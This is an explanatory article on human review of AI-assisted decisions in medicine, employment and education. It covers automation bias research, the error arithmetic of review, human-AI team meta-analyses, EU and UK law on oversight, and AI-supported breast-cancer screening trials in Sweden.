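# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in medicine, employment and education

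## What human review is, where it can sit and when it helps

Human review of an AI-assisted decision means that a person examines an AI system's output about an individual case and can change the result. The output might be a suggested diagnosis, a ranking of job applicants, a recommendation to dismiss a worker or a mark on an essay. Many laws and professional rules in medicine, employment and education require this review, mostly on the reasoning that software makes mistakes and an attentive person will notice them. Researchers began examining that reasoning decades before today's AI systems existed, first with pilots and industrial plant operators, and more recently with doctors, students and paid online workers.

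This definition of human review is narrower than everyday use. It excludes an engineer who measures a system's average accuracy before launch, because the engineer is reviewing the system rather than a particular case. It also excludes a clerk who passes outputs along without authority to change them. Rubber-stamping is excluded too, but it is harder to tell from real review because the person has the authority and the file, yet approves without examining the case.

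### Five placements

What a reviewer can catch depends a good deal on placement, the point at which the person acts.

| When the person acts | In a clinic | At an employer | In a school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI output | A radiologist records a reading of a scan, then opens the software's reading | A recruiter scores an application before the software's score appears | A teacher marks an essay, then compares the mark with the program's |
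| After seeing it | A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis and accepts or changes it | A manager receives a recommendation to dismiss someone and signs or refuses | A teacher receives an essay with a proposed grade and confirms or alters it |
| Only on cases the AI selects | A nurse calls the patients whom the software scores as high-risk | A recruiter reads the applications that the software scores as borderline | An examiner marks the scripts on which the program has low confidence |
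| On a sample afterwards | A senior doctor re-reads fifty closed cases a month | A personnel officer checks every twentieth automated rejection | A head of department re-marks one script in ten |
| On appeal | A patient disputes a refusal of treatment and a doctor looks again | A dismissed worker asks a manager to reconsider | A student contests a grade and a teacher re-marks the work |

Judging first costs the most labour, because the person does the whole job and the AI saves no time. In return the clinic or school gets an opinion that the AI has not coloured. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, recommend it as a remedy for uncritical agreement, together with audits of a sample of approvals, though they give no figures for how much either helps. They also use a vocabulary common in writing on AI governance, in which a person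 stands in, on or over the loop, and they match each position with its usual failure. People who approve every decision slide into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. People who watch for exceptions lose vigilance, and people who look only at totals learn late of harm to individuals. (Looking only at totals is not human review in the sense above, since nobody opens a single case.)

Letting the AI select the cases is a form of triage, in which an AI score determines which cases get more human attention, less, or none. Some breast-screening programmes sort mammograms this way. Triage can save a lot of review work, but an error in a case the software does not select never reaches a person. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this kind of selection for payment errors in the main US food-benefit programme, where the errors are made by benefit agencies and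 not by an AI. In the central scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. With AI detection at 60%, 17 jurisdictions in the simulation reached the error target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 reached it when ordinary review of other cases continued alongside. Even if the AI flagged every error it is able to detect, there would still be types of error it cannot detect, and only a person reviewing unflagged cases can find those.

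Checking a sample of decisions afterwards usually comes too late to help the people affected, but an employer or examination board can use it to estimate how often the system and its reviewers make mistakes. Appeals reveal only the errors that somebody notices and objects to. Students may complain about marks that are too low, but not about marks that are too high. A rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked the applications has little to appeal against.

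### Automation bias, from the cockpit to the clinic

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, including when it is wrong. The term comes from aviation. In the late 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make two kinds of error. A pilot makes an omission error by failing to act because the automation gave no warning, and a commission error by following an automated cue that is wrong. The researchers attributed both to using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information. In medicine, a radiologist can make an omission error by missing a tumour that the software did not mark, and a doctor can make a commission error by prescribing a drug that the software should not have suggested.

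In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She thought people were badly suited to both jobs. Studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so an operator is likely to miss a rare fault. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skill, and unused skill decays (later writers call this deskilling), so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the system fails. Bainbridge also wrote that the monitor has been "given an impossible task",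 because if a computer was installed to make up for inadequate human judgement, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to reject.

The problems of rare errors and decaying skills also arise in hospitals and schools, but not all of this applies there. A plant operator faces a fast, continuous process, whereas a doctor or teacher usually has one case at a time, some minutes to think, and often information that the software lacks.

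Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on these problems. They found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not fix this. Automation bias also affected both experts and beginners, in teams as well as individually, and they concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If so, the EU's duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias would not prevent the bias, although it might still reduce it.

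Automation bias leads to over-reliance, or following the AI when it is wrong. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, or rejecting the AI when it is right, which gets less attention than it deserves in discussions of human review. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as evidence independent of their own reading.

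Deference has to be measured carefully, because a reviewer who approves a wrong output may have deferred to it or may have made the same mistake independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, uses a measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012, which counts the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. An organisation can use this measure only if its reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output. Experience may also matter more than the 2010 review suggests. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites a finding by Dreiseitl and Binder (2005) that less experienced physicians more often revised their diagnoses when a decision-support system disagreed with them.

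### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a reviewer sees every output. Write *e* for the AI's error rate. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, *w*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to a wrong result. Errors that slip through make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, and errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − *e*)*w*, so the error rate after review is

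*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review lowers the error rate only if *e·c* is greater than (1 − *e*)·*w*, that is, if the reviewer removes more errors than he or she adds. Here are three versions of the same 1,000 cases, with a reviewer who always catches 40% of the AI's errors:

| AI error rate | Wrongful override rate | AI's errors | Errors not caught | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review |
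|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 5% | 1% | 50 | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 6 | 9.9 | 15.9 |

In the bottom row, the reviewer is as good as in the row above and the AI is much better, but review now does harm because there are 990 correct outputs to spoil and only ten errors to find. For review to reduce errors, the catch rate must be more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the wrongful override rate. That factor is 19 when the AI errs in 5% of cases and 99 when it errs in 1%. A reviewer with a 40% catch rate can spoil at most about 2.1% of correct outputs with the weaker AI, and about 0.4% with the stronger one, before review does more harm than good. A reviewer who approves every output, so that *c* and *w* are both zero, leaves the error rate unchanged.

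The number of errors left after review also depends on which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose the AI in the first row passes only 100 of the 1,000 cases to the reviewer, including 30 of its 50 errors. At the same rates, the reviewer corrects 12 errors and spoils about two correct outputs, leaving about 40 errors instead of 58.5. The reviewer corrects eight fewer errors than when seeing every case, but avoids introducing about 26 errors among the 880 correct outputs that are not reviewed. Getting below the original 50 errors depends on whether the AI can identify, at least roughly, the cases it is likely to get wrong. If the 100 cases were chosen at random, they would contain about five errors, and review would leave the total slightly above 50.

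The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. An unnecessary second interview takes an hour or so, while a wrongful dismissal can deprive someone of a livelihood. In the bottom row the reviewer catches four errors and adds 9.9, so the review is still worth having if an error caught is at least two and a half times as serious as an error added.

Reviewers' time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this cost in a rule for deciding which items on a scanned document a person should check. Suppose an item is correct with probability *q*, an error costs *L*, a review costs *k*, and a reviewed item is still wrong with probability *r*. Accepting the item costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *k* + *rL*, so review is cheaper only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*. If *r* is 2% and a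 review costs a hundredth of what an error costs, a person should check any item less than 97% likely to be right. If a review costs a tenth of what an error costs, the cut-off drops to 88%, so no single confidence threshold can suit every kind of decision. The paper warns that reviewers differ in skill, queues cause delay and errors may be correlated, and the rule accounts for none of these.

### Fewer errors, and harder ones

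A more serious simplification is that the worked cases hold *c* and *w* steady while *e* falls, as though reviewers had fixed abilities. In practice, both *c* and *w* depend on which errors the AI makes.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured this with face recognition. The software computes a similarity score for two photographs and declares a match if the score passes a threshold, so a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. For each of four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy, the researchers picked out pairs of different people whom the algorithm would wrongly match, and sorted the pairs into three bands by threshold. At thresholds in the loosest band, the software wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of different people. In the strictest band, it wrongly matches between one in 100,000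 and one in a million. Then 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison each judged twelve pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person.

The volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches in the loosest band and 21% in the strictest, so their catch rate fell from about 91% to 79%. (The paper's discussion says at one point that detection "dropped by more than half", but its figures show only that misses more than doubled.) A drift towards answering "same person" does not explain the whole change, because a separate measure of how well the volunteers could tell the two kinds of pair apart, regardless of any leaning towards one answer, also fell, from 1.81 to 1.24. The miss rate varied nearly twofold among the four algorithms, so a buyer cannot tell from a system's accuracy alone how well people will be able to check it.

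The strict setting still leaves fewer false matches overall. Among ten million pairs of different people, a threshold of one in 1,000 lets through 10,000 false matches, of which the volunteers would miss about 850. A threshold of one in 100,000 lets through 100, of which they would miss about 21. Reviewers therefore catch fewer false matches at the strict setting, but they can do just as much harm by rejecting true ones. The volunteers failed to accept a third of the true matches, a wrongful override rate of 33%. At these rates, review reduces the total number of errors only if more than about a quarter of the matches the software declares are false, and a system with that many false matches would be very poor.

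That figure probably understates how well reviewers perform. The researchers deliberately chose the hardest pairs of both kinds and counted "I am not sure" as "different people", and the nine-to-three mix may have made the volunteers more likely to give that answer. Trained examiners would probably do better, and for a police force, a wrong identification is far worse than having to recheck a correct one. But the photographs were sharper than those in ordinary use, and the volunteers never saw the software's verdict. Their misses therefore reflect only the difficulty of the pairs, whereas a reviewer at work would also have to contend with automation bias.

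### Experiments with people and AI together

One experiment shows how much the effect of human review depends on the task. Participants saw an AI prediction with each problem and then decided for themselves. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. People with the AI got only 10% of the birds wrong, compared with 27% for the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

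*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances in units of their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is the same difficulty that Bainbridge described. Neither explanations of the AI's output nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference.

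Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, using 420 papers that hardly overlap with the first set. People with AI again outperformed people alone (0.53) but fell short of whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35), though the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The new analysis does not report a comparable advantage for the combination where people were stronger than the AI, but it does link explanations to larger gains over people working alone. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. The main result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier, conventional analysis.

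How discouraging that result is depends on the alternative to review. If a hospital could lawfully let the software decide alone, it counts against review that doctor and software together do worse than the better of the two alone. If the law or the patients would not accept that, the alternative is an unaided doctor, and AI assistance improves on that on average. Besides accuracy, people want a reviewer who can hear an objection and answer for the outcome.

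Both analyses give some reason to rethink the usual arrangement, in which the AI and the person each make the whole decision and the person has the last word. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis left the final decision to a person, and only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided at least some of the work did better on both comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a lead for further experiments, since the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Results also varied so widely between experiments that the averages predict little about any particular clinic, firm or school.

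## European rules that cover all three settings

Two European laws on human review apply to hospitals, employers and schools. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions about people made by software alone. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, places duties on organisations that build or use certain AI systems. Neither law sets a minimum catch rate or a limit on wrongful overrides. Under the GDPR it matters whether a person really took part in a decision, and under the AI Act it matters whether a person could step in.

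### Decisions that software takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so it protects even people who never object. An automatic rejection of a job or university application would normally fall under it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In those cases, human review on appeal is enough. Where no exception applies, a person must take part in the decision before it takes effect.

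The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines of 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Lawyers call this meaningful human involvement. Without this requirement, any organisation could escape the ban by having an employee approve each decision with a click. Laux and Ruschemeier still find the required level of involvement unclear, and they think it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human made a decision. A rejected applicant, for example, receives the same letter however long the manager spent on the file.

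The Court of Justice widened the ban in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that its customers took the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it had not calculated it. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling, it can apply even where the bank employee had real power to decide differently.

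The same reasoning could cover a company that sells rankings of job applicants, if recruiters nearly always follow them. (Article 22 was also at issue in cases that drivers brought in Amsterdam after ride-hailing apps dismissed them.) But the Court gave no figure for how much reliance is too much, and the rate at which reviewers agree with the software is a poor guide. If an AI errs in 5% of cases, and a reviewer catches 40% of those errors and wrongly changes 1% of the correct outputs, the reviewer will approve about 97% of the AI's recommendations despite examining every case. A reviewer who never opens a file approves 100%, and a few dozen decisions are too few to distinguish the two reviewers reliably.

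The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 through its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision there now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). It also lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

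Failing the test has milder consequences in Britain than in the EU. A British organisation may now take most significant decisions by software alone if it informs the people affected and lets them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An employer can therefore reject applicants automatically and offer human review on appeal instead of before the decision, and schools can likewise move review to the appeal stage. The old restriction still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, including health data, so a hospital would usually need the patient's explicit consent or a specific basis in law to decide on treatment by software alone.

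### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk AI systems. The European Commission estimated that these would make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market. A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. The products are those covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, including the laws on medical devices. The uses are listed in Annex III. The table gives those that bear on medicine, employment and education, following the Act as adopted in 2024.

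| Setting | High-risk systems | Start of the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates; software used to decide on promotion, dismissal or working terms, to allocate tasks by behaviour or personality, or to monitor performance | 2 December 2027 |
| Education | Software used to decide on admission, evaluate learning, set the level of education a person can enter, or detect cheating during tests | 2 December 2027 |
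| Medicine: uses in Annex III | Software that sorts emergency calls or emergency patients, helps public bodies decide who is eligible for healthcare, or assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance | 2 December 2027 |
| Medicine: products in Annex I | AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs approval from an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Employers and schools originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the regulation that postponed these duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Another law firm, Freshfields, advises businesses that the underlying obligations have not changed.

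Many systems will have longer to comply than the table suggests. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended articles, includes an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm could therefore keep using a CV filter from 2026 without ever having to give its reviewers what the Act requires, as long as the vendor doesn't significantly change the design.

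Providers, the bodies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, can also take a system out of the high-risk class if they assess that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This may be because the system only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment, or because it checks a judgement that a person has already made. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that looks for marks out of line with a teacher's usual pattern. Lighter treatment makes some sense there because the teacher has judged first. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority checks the provider's assessment before launch, and that a system meant only to support a decision may still determine it through automation bias. Their objection has less force for software that ranks applicants, since the Act always treats an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people.

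### What reviewers must be able to do

Article 14 is mostly about design. Under the amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely. For an essay-marking program, this might mean telling teachers that it is unreliable on very short answers, showing which features of an essay lowered the mark, and letting a teacher change the mark or switch the program off.

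None of this obliges anyone to approve each output. Article 14 requires that people "are enabled" to override the system, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". A teacher may have the power to overrule any mark without having to look at every one. The article's last paragraph confirms this reading by adding a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. The requirement for two people to confirm would be unnecessary if Article 14 already required a person to confirm the output of every high-risk system.

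Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a school could let a program issue marks while a teacher watched for anomalies and re-marked a sample. Whether the GDPR allowed this would depend on how much the marks mattered and whether an exception applied. In a joint opinion on the draft Act, the EU's data-protection bodies suggested that qualified human oversight could secure the right in Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier disagree, because a reviewer can be competent, well trained and aware of automation bias while the score still effectively decides the case, as in SCHUFA. An organisation that complies with the AI Act may therefore still be taking automated decisions that the GDPR forbids.

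The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must choose the reviewers. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must choose people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. The article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per reviewer, though both affect how carefully reviewers can check.

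Deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and must suspend a system if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or assists in a decision about them, which partly addresses the problem of rejected applicants never learning that software ranked the applications. The Act lets member states protect workers more strongly, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The EU's Platform Work Directive has further rules for people who work through apps.

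A person who knows that software played a part in a decision can then ask for an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of almost any Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that the right may have limited practical effect, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide an equivalent right, and the GDPR contains one. But the GDPR right to an account of the logic involved is tied to the automated decisions covered by its Article 22. Article 86 also covers decisions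 in which a person had a genuine say, so it could add most where there is human review.

Article 86 gives patients less than it gives workers and students. It covers only Annex III systems, which do not include a radiology program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Patients therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis reached with such a program, though national medical law may give them one. The article's starting date is also open to dispute. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a deployer could argue that no system is high-risk until then, so no explanation is owed.

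### The critics' case

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they make matters worse. The policies permit an algorithm on condition that a person oversees it, and rely on that person to catch its mistakes and biases. Green argues from experimental evidence that people cannot do this reliably, since they follow bad advice, reject good advice and get little help from explanations. He concludes that the requirement nevertheless makes flawed systems look safe and gives them unearned legitimacy. He argues that agencies can then adopt systems they could not otherwise defend, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee using the system rather than on the officials who chose it or the company that sold it. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that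 the algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and to submit that case to public scrutiny.

Green's claim that people cannot review AI decisions effectively is too strong as a general rule, because Vaccaro and colleagues found tasks on which people and AI together beat either alone. But his argument holds even if review fails only for some tasks, because a law that requires review without evidence that it works will allow AI to be used for those tasks too.

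His claim about legitimacy is harder to assess because it depends on what agencies would have done without the requirement. Some would have dropped the algorithm, and others would have used it without a reviewer. This criticism applies less to the AI Act than to a policy whose only safeguard is a human reviewer. Article 14 treats oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain after a provider has met separate requirements, such as those for data quality, accuracy and robustness. A system that is too inaccurate should fail those requirements however good its reviewers are.

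Laux and Ruschemeier focus on the duty concerning automation bias, which they believe is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Psychologists attribute the bias to screen design, workload, fatigue, training, task difficulty and whether reviewers are accountable for the outcome. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet Article 14 puts the duty on the provider alone, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as only a requirement to notify users. A provider would then consider its duty met once a hospital's software displayed a warning about over-reliance, even if the doctor who saw it had sixty scans left to read.

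The duty would also be difficult to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong approval is weak evidence of bias, which usually shows only across many decisions. Re-enacting those decisions as an experiment would cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who study the conditions of review, including time stamps in the records. The case would be clear if a manager had approved forty dismissals in forty seconds, but most cases would be harder to judge.

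Many decisions also have no agreed right answer against which to measure automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider promises that its software will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An employer may reasonably think the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's 80% rule. If the reviewer accepts the list, nobody can say with confidence whether that was automation bias or sound judgement.

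Constant warnings against trusting software too much could also lead reviewers to reject correct outputs, which costs the deployer money and may harm the people concerned. The Act does not name this opposite tendency.

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) accept that people can oversee a narrow tool, such as one that produces a risk score, because they bring in context and decide whether the score makes sense, which the tool does not do. A general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT, instead writes the summary or analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out. If the reviewer works it out, the model has saved no labour, and if the reviewer does neither, there has been no real check. Relins and Birks conclude that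 an organisation can have the promised time savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

How far this holds depends on the type of error. Suppose a language model condenses a patient's sixty-page record into one page. A doctor can compare a stated dose with the prescription in seconds, so checking what the summary contains is much quicker than writing it. Finding out whether the summary omits an allergy may require reading all sixty pages. Even then, the doctor does not have to write the summary, so checking reduces the time saved without eliminating it. This is still a serious problem for hospitals and schools that counted on the full time saving when they set staffing levels.

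Relins and Birks also doubt that anyone can reliably separate high-stakes uses from the rest. A summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. A program that summarises references for a recruiter could similarly pass as preparatory, and the AI Act makes preparatory work one of the grounds on which a provider can declare an Annex III system not to be high-risk.

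### Testing whether review works

One reply to the critics is that review has purposes other than accuracy. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the EU's focus on automation bias makes sense as a choice to tolerate some human error to keep the power to decide with people. A society might reasonably prefer that a person answer for a dismissal even if software would make slightly fewer mistakes. This argument supports having a human decision-maker, but not one who approves the software's output without examining it.

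Laux and Ruschemeier also think that the Act can support stricter duties than its wording on awareness suggests. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so they think a warning that changes nothing should not count as compliance. They would read Article 26 together with Article 14, which would oblige deployers to address the causes of automation bias that they control. They think the technical standards being written to accompany the Act should provide the details and refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty keeps up with the evidence and covers biases other than automation bias.

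*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation complies. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that reviewers have had training, have heard about automation bias and have a stop button. This takes few resources, but an organisation can pass even if its reviewers miss most of the errors. The second is an experiment in which reviewers work with the system for a set period while researchers record which errors the reviewers find and whether they override the right outputs. Researchers could also compare different ways of organising the work, for example by having half the teachers mark an essay before seeing the program's mark.

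Such experiments would meet part of Green's demand for evidence. But they require specialists and money, and a result from one hospital may not hold in another, or in the same hospital after a software update. They also require known right answers, which may not exist for fairness in hiring. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. This is practical but could miss the cases that matter most, because a firm with excellent paperwork would raise no doubts even if its reviewers were inattentive. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, since an organisation can always justify its choices afterwards.

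Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) recommends in its guide to human oversight that providers build in a "forced error" mode. In this mode, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether reviewers notice them. In one example, the software behind an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem and enter the correct dose. AESIA confines the mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could harm a patient. Deployers would run it before launch and again as training.

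The guide is also stricter than the Act about when review should happen. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many, and it advises against relying on people to reverse automated actions afterwards. The guide is not legally binding and predates the July 2026 amendments. AESIA does not explain how reviewers with many cases should avoid approving them by habit, although the forced-error test could reveal whether they do. The guide also recommends that systems record the AI's proposal and the person's final decision. A deployer can use those records to calculate how often reviewers change an output, but not how often they are right to change it.

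A forced-error test has to be fairly large to be informative. If a reviewer catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of the catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The test also needs plenty of correct outputs, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. A reviewer who wrongly overrides none of 100 correct outputs could still have a true wrongful-override rate of up to about 3%. That is above the 2.1% limit for a reviewer with a 40% catch rate and an AI that errs in 5% of cases. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the limit for the same reviewer is 0.4%, and showing that the reviewer stays below it would take about 750 correct outputs with no wrongful overrides.

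Reviewers may also behave differently in a test. They know that some outputs are wrong, and they see errors far more often than at work, where one case in a hundred may contain a mistake and they have a full day's files to review. The catch rate in a forced-error test is therefore likely to be higher than in daily use. A deployer can narrow the difference by planting few errors and giving reviewers their usual workload, but with fewer errors the test has to run longer.

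## Breast-cancer screening in Sweden and Spain

Breast-cancer screening is one of the few fields in which researchers have tested human review on real cases, with an ordinary workload and with cancer as rare as it usually is. Screening programmes invite women for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts) every year or two. Radiologists check the images for signs of cancer and recall women for further tests if they see something suspicious. Screening finds cancer in about five or six women in a thousand, so radiologists look at many normal images for each cancer they find.

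### Double reading and the cancers it misses

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every woman's images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more cancer for roughly every 2,300 extra readings. Many countries are short of radiologists to do this extra work.

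Programmes differ in how independently the two radiologists work. In Skåne, the region around Malmö in southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision and may defer to it, much as reviewers defer to software. In Córdoba, Spain, the two radiologists read separately. Radiologists in Skåne can also take a doubtful case to a consensus meeting, where two of them look again and decide together.

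Double reading still misses cancers. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers tend to be more dangerous than those that screening finds, so their number is an important measure of how well a programme works. Better reading could not prevent them all, because some leave no visible trace on the earlier images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs in only 37.

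### The Swedish trial: one reader or two

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10, on a scale that puts about a tenth of exams at each score. Exams scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two.

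The radiologists saw the software's risk score before reading each exam. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas on the image, but the radiologists read the exam first without the marks and then with them. They had instructions to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores, except for obvious false alarms. At least one person looked at every woman's images, whatever the score.

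Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group, a fall of 44%. The main question was whether this saving led to more interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, give the final results:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
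|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

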